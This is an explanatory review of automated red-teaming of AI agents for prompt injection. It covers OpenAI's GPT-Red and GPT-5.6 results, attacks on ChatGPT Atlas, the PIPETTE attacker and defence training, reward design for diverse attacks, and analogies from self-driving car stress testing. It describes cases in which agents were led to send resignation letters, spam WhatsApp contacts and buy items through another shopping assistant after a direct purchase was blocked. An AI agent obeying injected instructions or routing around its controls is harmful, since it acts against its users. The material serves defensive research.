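Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and all the attacks on coding agents. On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 defended successfully in more than 50% of cases, and in 89% on the set where it did best. A substantial share of strong attacks therefore still worked, although the attacks were deliberately hard and grading errors mean that no model could score 100% on every set.

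In the recreated contest, GPT-Red used its query tool to attack each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards. Its success rate fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the original human attacks, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

The 4% figure isn't directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because the two measure different things. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the later figure, according to the system card, is the number of successes divided by the number of queries to the defender. An adversary that made 30 queries in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded exactly once in each would have broken every scenario, but its success rate by the later measure would be 40 / 1,200, or 3.3%. GPT-5.6 is surely harder to break than GPT-5.1, because the rate fell steadily on a single measure over successive models. But we can't tell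 from a rate below 4% how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually broke.

Resistance to direct injections improved even more. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of a set of fake-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three variants, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It also reports that the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer and that its robustness does not come from refusing legitimate requests.

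These results show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the adversary it had trained against. Programs in the Go experiments could usually do the same, but then lost to a new adversary trained after their last update. GPT-Red is comparable to the earlier adversary in those experiments, because OpenAI finished training it before training GPT-5.6. A harder test would be to train a new adversary against the finished model, as Yin and colleagues did with two of its variants.

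### Why a small adversary still breaks Luna and Terra

Against the two GPT-5.6 variants on which it had trained, the 4-billion-parameter adversary of Yin and colleagues succeeded far more often than GPT-Red.

| Target | GPT-Red, contest scenarios | Small adversary, AgentDyn | Small adversary trained on this target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.77% | 2.9% | No |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | Yes |
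| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | Yes |

*GPT-Red's figures, as TechRepublic reports them, are successes per query. The small adversary's are successes per attempt.*

The table counts single attempts, so the number of attempts does not explain the gap. GPT-Red could even learn from one query to the next, which the small adversary could not do.

The choice of variant alone can't explain it either. GPT-Red did about equally badly against Sol and the two smaller variants, so OpenAI's headline result doesn't hold only for Sol. Luna was the most resistant of the three to GPT-Red but the least resistant to the small adversary.

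It is less clear whether the three variants had the same training. The OpenAI system card describes the training of the whole family together, and Wallace and colleagues refer only to GPT-5.6. On a set of known attacks through search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.910, Terra 0.946 and Luna 0.897, compared with 0.423 for GPT-5.1. These similar scores suggest that all three had some training of this kind, or that the smaller models inherited its effects from a larger one, but they don't show that each variant had the same amount. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT while the July versions stayed in use in other products. Yin and colleagues don't specify which version they attacked.

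The benchmarks differ in ways that should favour the small adversary. The contest usually required the agent's reply to hide the attack, while AgentDyn requires only the harmful action. Based on the share of harmful actions that passed in the original contest, dropping the concealment requirement might multiply the success rate by two to four. That would explain much of the gap for Terra, but not for Luna, where the rates differ by a factor of about 24.

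The harmless instructions in AgentDyn may also help the small adversary, and some of the benchmark's attack goals look innocent. One is to make the agent open an issue in somebody's code repository and praise the work. GPT-Red's training goals included stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. A model trained to detect that sort of harm may be less likely to flag an instruction to post a friendly comment. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it is consistent with how the small adversary presents its goal as a routine step in the user's task.

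The most convincing explanation is the order of training. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, whereas the small adversary trained on the finished Luna and Terra. Yin and colleagues found that their adversary succeeded in 1.9% of attempts on the GitHub cases before training on Terra and 29.2% afterwards. Against Sol, which it had never trained on, it did no better than GPT-Red.

This explanation is also incomplete, because the small adversary succeeded in 21.4% of attempts against the newer GPT-6-Luna as well, without any training on that model. It had apparently learned a style of attack that works on several models and that GPT-Red may seldom have used against GPT-5.6 during training. If so, OpenAI's method covered a smaller share of possible attacks than its scale suggests.

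Testing each adversary on the other's benchmark would help separate these explanations. Outsiders can do half of this, because Dziemian and colleagues have published their contest environment, though without most of the attacks. Only OpenAI can do the other half, because it keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't get it. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers the model too dangerous to share. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means that nearly all the evidence on GPT-Red comes from OpenAI, which built it, sells the defenders and graded most of the tests.

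## Trained attackers in the patching of deployed agents

Before announcing GPT-Red, OpenAI used a trained attacker to repair ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser launched in October 2025. In the browser's agent mode, the model read pages, clicked and typed for the user. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a security update released after the company's own attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections.

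### The Atlas attacker and its repair loop

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. While it reasons about an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before it settles on a final version. Some of these attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the record shows where an attack failed, which a final score of 0 would not. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they cannot see the agent's reasoning.

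In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. After the update, according to Dataconomy's *ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (2025), the agent recognised the injection while scanning the inbox and alerted the user.

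OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around the model. These safeguards can stop an attack even when the model fails to resist it, so a test of the model alone would not measure their effect.

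OpenAI did not publish the attacker's success rate before or after the update. It also left out how many attacks the attacker found, how many simulated runs they took, and how a retrained attacker did against the repaired agent. The resignation email example is no substitute for these results, because OpenAI had used that same attack to harden Atlas. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, list no prompt-injection fix or test result up to 10 March 2026.

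Some outside experts doubted the approach from the start. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security argued that automated testing catches obvious failures but does not settle what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

In January 2026, the security firm Zenity told OpenAI that it had successfully attacked Atlas. A fake newsletter page with hidden instructions in Hebrew made the agent open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* adds that Atlas's filters caught only threats in English, and that the researchers told the agent it was in a test environment with fake users. In late 2025, contestants had beaten nine models with a similar story about a simulation.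 Neither report gives the date of Zenity's tests, so the firm may have attacked the version before the December update. Zenity found Atlas the best protected of the browser tools it tested.

Zenity also got Atlas to put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart. OpenAI's controls blocked Atlas from buying it directly, but the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to buy it, and the assistant did.

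OpenAI told reporters that it had since updated Atlas and extended the protections to the browser features of its new ChatGPT app. It scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and a note on its *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) confirms the withdrawal. None of these statements includes an attack rate. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a sixfold drop in failures from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but the figure covers only direct injections, and Atlas faced indirect ones.

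### More attacks, weaker agents

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested on small open models whether an attacker that finds more working attacks leads to a better repair. They ran the attackers RL-Hammer and PISmith on AgentDyn's 560 cases and kept every attack that worked at any point in training. They then trained the agent on each attacker's collection, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning it to act as it had on the same task without the injection.

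The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the chat format. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise their texts over about 250 attempts per case. The last two columns of the table give the highest of the three success rates. PIPETTE-Red is the researchers' own attacker.

| Agent | Attacker | Training cases broken | Attacks collected | Worst rate after reinforcement learning | Worst rate after fine-tuning |
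|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on its attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Zorz covered this result in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 20 November 2026), which names PIPETTE and gives the same figures. Zorz wrote that agents trained on the larger set of attacks were easier to hijack. The comparison is with agents trained on the smaller set, not with untrained ones.

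Only one of the differences is large. After reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 cases with PISmith's collection and 11 with RL-Hammer's. The other three comparisons differ by one or two cases, and one of those favours PISmith. He and colleagues picked the 40 cases because fixed attacks had already succeeded in them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak points.

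The comparison varies both the attacker and the number of attacks. PIPETTE-Red collected the most attacks and produced the most resistant agents, so a large collection does no harm in itself. Training one agent on half of PISmith's collection and another on all of it would isolate the effect of size.

A large collection of attacks can still be poor for training if most of them use the same trick, because training uses only part of the collection. PIPETTE's defence training runs for 200 steps of 12 tasks, and a quarter of the tasks contain no attack, so the agent sees about 1,800 attacked tasks. If 95% of a collection relied on one trick, only about 90 of those tasks would use a different one. Once the agent resists the common trick every time, it learns nothing from further examples of it.

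### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker has three strategies, which work 60%, 55% and 50% of the time. Using them equally often earns an average reward of 0.55, while always using the first earns 0.60. In general, if the attacker picks strategy i with probability pᵢ, and that strategy works with probability sᵢ, its average reward is:

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

This sum is largest when all the probability goes to the best strategy, even if the next best is almost as good. An attacker could get more reward by matching strategies to cases, but it would have to try each strategy often enough to learn where it works. A strategy it has stopped using gets no rewards, so training can't bring it back. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

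Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem at OpenAI in what they believed was the first automated method for finding indirect prompt injections. They first had a language model write thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. One goal was to make the target urge the user to exercise daily. The attacker then wrote five attacks in a row for each goal, and from the second onwards it earned more for attacks unlike its earlier ones:

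variety reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack

A program measures similarity by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the directions of the lists. The topic can dominate this comparison, so two attacks that use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article, can look different because their harmful subjects differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each embedding that the goals account for. In a toy version with one number for topic and one for style, attacks at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) point in very different directions. Removing the topic turns both into (0, 1), so the variety reward is 0.

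They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, style variety is 0 when attacks are identical in style.

| Attacker | Injections: success | Injections: style variety | Jailbreaks: success | Jailbreaks: style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to attack | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded mainly for success | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Earlier "curiosity" method | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
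| Separate goals, one attack each | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Five attacks, any difference rewarded | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
| Five attacks, difference in style rewarded | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded mainly for success wrote almost the same jailbreak every time. Rewarding style restored much of the variety but made the attacker somewhat less successful. The figures are averages of three training runs whose results often differed widely, so small gaps between rows mean little.

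### How attackers game a variety score

Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its variety score by padding attacks with arbitrary text, so they added a reward for brevity. They also multiplied the rewards instead of adding them. With multiplication, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. Adding the scores would give both attacks 1.0, so the attacker could neglect variety.

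A good score on a variety measure doesn't guarantee real variety. The curiosity method scored better on these measures than the attacker rewarded mainly for success, but its attacks looked much the same to a human reader. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding differences in wording and meaning, but their attacker kept using the same trick while changing capital letters, rephrasing or adding irrelevant text in front. An attacker can also earn PISmith's bonus for varied output without changing its strategy. As He and colleagues point out, the bonus shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough, which removes the pressure to explore just when one strategy has started to succeed.

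### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE-Red rewards new strategies instead of new wording. After each successful attack, a small language model lists the strategies in it and explains each one without mentioning the task. One strategy is to claim that the user's task is finished and then issue new instructions. Another is to present the attacker's goal as a to-do item, so that it looks like part of the agent's existing work.

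An algorithm called sparse dictionary learning condenses these explanations into 32 basic strategies. It turns each explanation into a list of numbers x, then looks for a dictionary D, shared by all explanations, and weights γ for each one, that minimise the total of:

½‖x − Dγ‖² + α‖γ‖₁

The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the explanation. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, so each explanation draws on only a few entries. The number α sets the balance between the two.

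For a new attack, the program finds the five most relevant entries, and a larger language model rates how completely they explain it. The resulting explainability score (ES) runs from 0 for an unknown strategy to 1 for a familiar one. On top of its normal reward for success, the attacker earns a bonus in proportion to:

success × (1 − ES)

Rewording an old strategy earns almost no bonus, and a failed attack earns none, however unusual it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding new strategies and keeping the old ones. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could keep earning the bonus by repeating one new strategy, and if it held only recent attacks, the attacker could return to strategies it had used earlier.

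The researchers used the same score to measure how well each collection covered ChatInject's attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's coverage stalled or fell after about the first 50 steps. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

An attacker might game this score too, by disguising a familiar trick so that the first language model describes it as new. He and colleagues have not compared the grader's ratings with human judgement. The trained agents' resistance to other attacks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the score. But PIPETTE-Red also practised on 12 cases per step, compared with 4 for the other two attackers, so it visited each case about three times as often. The published ablations vary only the defender's training, so they don't separate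 the effect of the strategy reward from that of the extra practice.

### Training the agent without making it timid

Training on attacks can make an agent give up too easily. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that completes fewer tasks also has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's goal, so its lower hijack rate may partly reflect lost ability.

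PIPETTE's defence training, PIPETTE-Blue, teaches the agent to check two things before it acts: whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and a smaller reward for making the checks.

A further reward applies to individual tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. During training, the program knows where the injection is. It calculates how likely the agent would be to write each token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it:

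token reward = log (probability if told to ignore / probability if told to obey)

Suppose the first token of an unwanted payment has probability 0.02 under the first instruction and 0.60 under the second. Ignoring a correction for the average token, its reward is log(0.02/0.60) ≈ −3.4, which the program limits to −2. This discourages the payment itself, whereas a single reward for the whole run would also penalize the harmless steps before it.

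In tests on Qwen3-4B, the reward for the final outcome accounted for most of the security gain, cutting ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. The checks then lowered it to 2.4%, and the token reward lowered it to 1.4%. The token reward had a larger effect on usefulness, raising the share of ordinary tasks completed from 60.8% to 64.9%.

### Results on fixed and adaptive attacks

The main results compare PIPETTE with two other defences that change the model's weights, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. The fixed-attack column is an average over five attacks, each run on 420 AgentDojo cases. The two searches ran on the 40 weak points.

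| Agent | Defence | Fixed attacks | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
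| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.3% | – | – | 61.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.5% | – | – | 64.9% |

PIPETTE kept the agents about as useful as before, since each of the 97 tasks is worth about one percentage point. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, fixed attacks succeeded against the PIPETTE agents in 0.5% to 1.8% of cases on average. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the PIPETTE agent finished the user's task less often while under attack from the two searches, in 87.5% and 90% of cases, compared with 97.5% for the undefended agent.

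He and colleagues also compared PIPETTE with defences that leave the model unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, two of these resisted ChatInject better than PIPETTE, which let through 1.4% of attacks. PromptGuard, a filter, let through 0.2%, and CaMeL, which separates planning from reading outside material, let through 1.0%. But under that attack the agent finished only 16% of users' tasks with PromptGuard and 34% with CaMeL, compared with 58% with PIPETTE.

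The searches used an attacking model with only 4 billion parameters and no instructions written for PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker would probably do better. PIPETTE also makes only one pass, in which the attacker trains against the original agent and the agent then trains on the attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the repaired agent. They suspect that an attacker starting again from its original model might succeed too rarely against the repaired agent to learn anything.

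### Testing each new version

A team that repeatedly repairs an agent can use its old attackers as regression tests, which check that a change has not brought back an old fault. An update made for another reason, such as to improve speed or add a tool, might undo an earlier repair. A frozen attacker can detect this even if the exact attack texts that once worked now fail. The team should also run the attacker against the old version of the agent. If its success rate has dropped there too, the problem is probably in the test.

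Passing this test is weak evidence of security because the agent has usually trained on that attacker's output. In an invented example, an attacker succeeded in 40% of cases against version 1, and the team then trained version 2 on those attacks.

| Old attacker, unchanged | Same attacker, retrained on version 2 | Attacker never used for repairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 35% | The repair covers only familiar attacks |
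| 2% | 6% | 5% | The repair works more broadly |
| 2% | 0%, no reward in training | 30% | Retraining failed at a cold start |

The old attacker gives the same result every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B agents are a real example of this problem. Fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both the SecOPD and PIPETTE versions, but genetic search succeeded in 30% of its cases on one and 5% on the other.

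The team should therefore retrain a copy of the attacker against each new version, as researchers did with the Go adversaries, and keep the original for regression tests. If the copy earns no rewards, the team can first train it against saved intermediate versions of the agent, which are easier targets, much as Yin and colleagues used easier targets before GPT-5.6-Terra.

A retrained attacker may still favour its old style, so the team also needs held-back attackers, whose attacks never enter the agent's training. These should have new tasks and use a different method, because a second PISmith attacker might learn the same trick as the first. PIPETTE's training and test benchmarks have no tasks in common, but they share email and banking tools, and some attack goals are similar. Once the team uses a held-back attacker's findings to repair the agent, that attacker becomes another regression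 test, and the team needs a new one to hold back.

Results should also include the number of cases and the number of attempts per case. Ten attempts and 250 can give very different rates. Even if the 40 cases had been a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a success.

Results should also state what information the attacker had. The Atlas attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, while the searches in the PIPETTE study were given the agent's actions and tool outputs. A low success rate is more reassuring when the attacker had more information and could use it.

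The number of agent runs each test needs will determine how often a team can use it. Running both searches on all 420 AgentDojo cases could take 209,160 agent runs for each defence, which is why He and colleagues used only 40 cases. Ten attempts per case by a frozen attacker would take 4,200 runs. A team could do that for most updates and save retraining and long searches for major releases.

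## How to specify a reasonable adversary for an AI agent

An attacker's success rate depends partly on what its testers let it do. It will nearly always win if it may rewrite the agent's tools, and nearly always lose if it may change only a single word on a web page. Researchers who test self-driving cars have had to set similar limits for years, and have tried two kinds of rule for deciding which crashes count as failures. A responsibility rule counts a crash only if the car under test behaved improperly, while a feasibility rule counts it only if the car could have avoided it.

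### Responsibility for a crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely crash, which may be a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* changes the reward so that such crashes no longer count. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS calculates a minimum safe distance from the speeds, reaction times and braking of two road users. When they are too close both lengthways and sideways, each must respond properly, such as by braking at a set minimum rate. The adversary earns the reward for a crash only if the share of time steps in which the car responded improperly exceeds a threshold.

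Under this rule, only the car's behavior determines whether a crash counts. The pedestrian may behave as badly as the simulator allows, so a crash can count even when both parties are at fault.

The researchers trained one adversary with the ordinary reward and one with the new reward, then drew 1,000 sequences of moves from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was most often not at fault in the crashes. With the new one, the car behaved improperly in every crash, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical example, a pedestrian walks out in front of the car, which fails to stop because of sensor errors. An engineer can learn more from that crash than from one where a pedestrian hits the side of a passing car.

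The verdict depends on numbers the tester chooses. With no reaction time, the safe distance from a pedestrian standing in the road is v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. At 11.1 metres per second (25 miles per hour) and the deceleration used in the study, this is about 9 metres. With a reaction time of one second, during which the car may also accelerate slightly, it is about 22 metres. The researchers set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly, and they warn that such choices affect which failures the search finds.

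They also tested a different remedy, which rewards the adversary for crashes unlike those it has already found. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures found with the ordinary reward involved a pedestrian approaching a stopped car. With the reward for variety, pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures. In four others the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely. These last ten failures may point to faults in the cars, and the adversary found them without any rule about blame.

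### Ranked rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, handle blame by ranking rules. Their rulebooks describe how the self-driving cars of their employer, nuTonomy, should behave, not what an adversary may do. Each rule gives every outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. If the rules are in a single order, the planner compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and moves to the next only if they tie.

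In one planning experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs nearly 13 metres to stop. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the planner steers the car into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before it hits something. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, the planner keeps the car in its lane, and it hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

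Two features of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks are useful for writing an adversary's constraints. Violation scores can be graded, so a car that has to exceed the speed limit gets a lower violation score if it does so only briefly. A new rule can also go at the bottom of the ranking without reversing any preference the existing rules have settled, which matters as a rulebook grows. nuTonomy's production system used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They did not use rulebooks to search for failures, so they have no results on how a rulebook affects the failures an adversary finds.

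How the rules are formalised matters as well as how they are ranked. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that tests driving systems against a ranked rulebook, changing the formalisation noticeably changed which behaviour ranked higher under the rulebook.

### Whether the car could have escaped

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, limit their adversary to what they call reasonable adversariality. They estimate the car's *largest feasible region*, the set of states from which at least one way of driving would keep it clear of every other vehicle. Let h be −1 while the nearest vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 when it is closer. The feasibility value of a state s is then:

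V(s) = the smallest, over all ways of driving, of the largest h that follows

If V(s) is zero or less, an escape exists. A neural network learned to estimate V from 300,000 interactions recorded with two different driving programs. Recordings of the tested car alone would have included only the escapes that this car manages.

While the car stays inside the feasible region, the adversary receives its usual reward for reaching a point on the car's route. When the car is outside the region or about to leave it, the adversary instead learns to reduce the danger. Chen and colleagues tested this adversary at junctions in two simulated towns, comparing it with an unconstrained adversary and with one that receives a fixed penalty whenever the car leaves the region.

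| Adversary | Crashes, Town05 | Crashes, Town02 | Distance when escape became impossible, Town05 | Same, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

For the runs that ended in a crash, the last two columns give the distance between the two vehicles when the car first could no longer avoid the crash. A shorter distance means the car could still have avoided the crash until the vehicles were closer together.

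Some of the crashes that disappeared may have been avoidable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every crash passes through states with no escape, if only in the last fraction of a second. Their training therefore also discourages crashes that the car could have avoided, which are the ones testers want to find. A more precise rule would check whether the car had an escape when the adversary committed to its manoeuvre. Zeng and colleagues' tool for driving scenarios does something similar by fixing the attacker's path before looking for a safe response.

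The constraint also made results depend less on which driving program the adversary had trained on. In Town05, a program called PlanT crashed in 61% of runs against an unconstrained adversary trained on a different program and in 45% against one trained on PlanT itself. With FREA, the figures were 10% and 9%. In Town02, FREA's figures were further apart, at 10% and 17%.

A feasible attack may still be illegal or bizarre. FREA's adversary has no map, so it crosses solid lines. After one failed attack, it reversed to try again. The estimated feasible region also changed with the training settings, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to limited data.

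### Adversaries with something to lose

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gives the adversary goals of its own. An adversary car earns a personal reward for keeping to its route and arriving quickly, plus an adversarial reward when the tested car has an accident or arrives very late. An adversary that rams the tested car usually loses its personal reward. The results below come from 1,000 runs of each version in a driving simulator with one adversary.

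| What the adversary's training included | Tested car failed | Adversary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own goals only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| The attack only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with more credit for moves close to the tested car | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| As above, with a check that the adversary contributed | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| As above, with failures replayed more often | 78.1% | 2.8% |

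Simply adding the two rewards produced an almost harmless adversary. The tested car rarely failed, so the adversary had few failures to learn from. Restricting an adversary can therefore cause a cold start, and testers may need better training methods to get useful results.

The full method nearly eliminated suicidal attacks, but Wachi does not check whether the tested car could have avoided the failure. In one published example, the tested car hits a rock while the adversary hits nothing. That looks like a fault in the tested car, but an adversary that drives carefully could still leave another car with no way to avoid a crash.

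### Reference drivers

CARS, a recent method from *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, holds the tested car responsible for a crash if a careful and competent driver, a concept from a United Nations regulation on automated driving, would have avoided it. The number of crashes that count against the car depends on how that driver is modeled. Three published models would have avoided 79.7%, 88.7% and 97.1% of the crashes that CARS produced on city streets.

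All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which reference driver the tester picks. That driver may also give the wrong answer for a whole class of situations. At roundabouts, the main reference driver would have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. The researchers attribute this to its responding by braking along its path, which resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles approach from the side. A human driver might have steered away.

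### A specification for a purchasing agent

The same ideas can be applied to an AI agent that buys supplies. In an invented example, a user asks the agent to order 20 boxes of printer paper from the cheapest of three suppliers, for no more than £200. The agent reads the suppliers' pages and places the order. Its specification is that it must place no order the user did not request. In temporal logic, this is:

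G (an order is placed → the order matches the request)

The arrow means "only if". Rules of this form suit agents well because software can record every tool call, so a program can check each order's product, quantity, supplier and total. It must also check for duplicate orders. Defining "matches" is the difficult part. If a supplier lies about its price and the agent picks the wrong supplier as a result, the order still matches the request as far as the agent could tell. Testers who care about that kind of fraud need a separate specification for it.

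The adversary edits a supplier's page under four rules, with the most important first:

1. It changes only one marked region of one page, such as a product note.
2. Its text is at most 500 characters long.
3. The user's task remains solvable.
4. The page remains plausible as a supplier's page.

The limit on the region comes first because an attempt that breaks it tests the agent against an attacker with different powers. Plausibility comes last because it is the hardest to judge reliably, whereas software can check the first two rules by comparing the page before and after the edit and counting characters.

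The third rule is the equivalent of a feasibility rule, but it must also require that the task can be completed, because an agent can avoid every unrequested order by ordering nothing. The agent must be able to buy the paper and nothing else, using only information it can see. To check this, testers can run a second agent on the edited page and tell it which text to ignore. If it still can't buy the paper, the edit has probably removed something essential, such as the price or the order button. The agent under test isn't told which text to ignore, so someone must also decide whether a careful buyer could have recognised the added text as untrustworthy.

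### Scoring five attempts

The prioritised reward of Qin and colleagues, in its corrected form, gives a valid attempt its margin. An attempt that breaks a rule gets −M, where M counts the most important broken rule and all the rules below it. (The largest possible margin is 1 here, so it drops out of the formula.)

A simple margin for this agent is −1 if it takes no step towards an unrequested order and −0.5 if it puts an unrequested item in the basket without buying it. If it places the order, the margin is the cost divided by £1,000, capped at 1. The final margin is the highest one reached at any point, so an agent that adds an unrequested item and then removes it still gets −0.5.

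| Edit to the page | What the agent does | Broken rule | Prioritised reward | Revised reward | 1 for a valid success, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note calls a £300 toner set a required part of every paper order | Orders the toner | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| A note recommends the toner set | Puts it in the basket, then removes it | – | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A note asks the buyer to add a £300 gift card | Ignores the note | – | −1 | −1 | 0 |
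| A note in capitals, supposedly from the agent's developer, demands £1,000 in gift cards | Orders them | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| The adversary also rewrites the checkout page | Orders £1,000 in gift cards | 1 | −4 | −5 | 0 |

Breaking only the length limit would score −3 under the prioritised reward, and making the task unsolvable would score −2.

The third and fourth attempts both score −1, although one is valid but had no effect and the other breaks a rule. An adversary that can't find a valid attack therefore has no reason to prefer the plausible page. Qin and colleagues prove that breaking a more important rule always scores lower than breaking a less important one, but their proof compares only attempts that break rules, so it does not exclude this tie.

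The revised reward removes it by measuring how badly the adversary broke its most important broken rule. Let v be the degree of violation, above 0 and at most 1. The penalty is then:

−(M + v)

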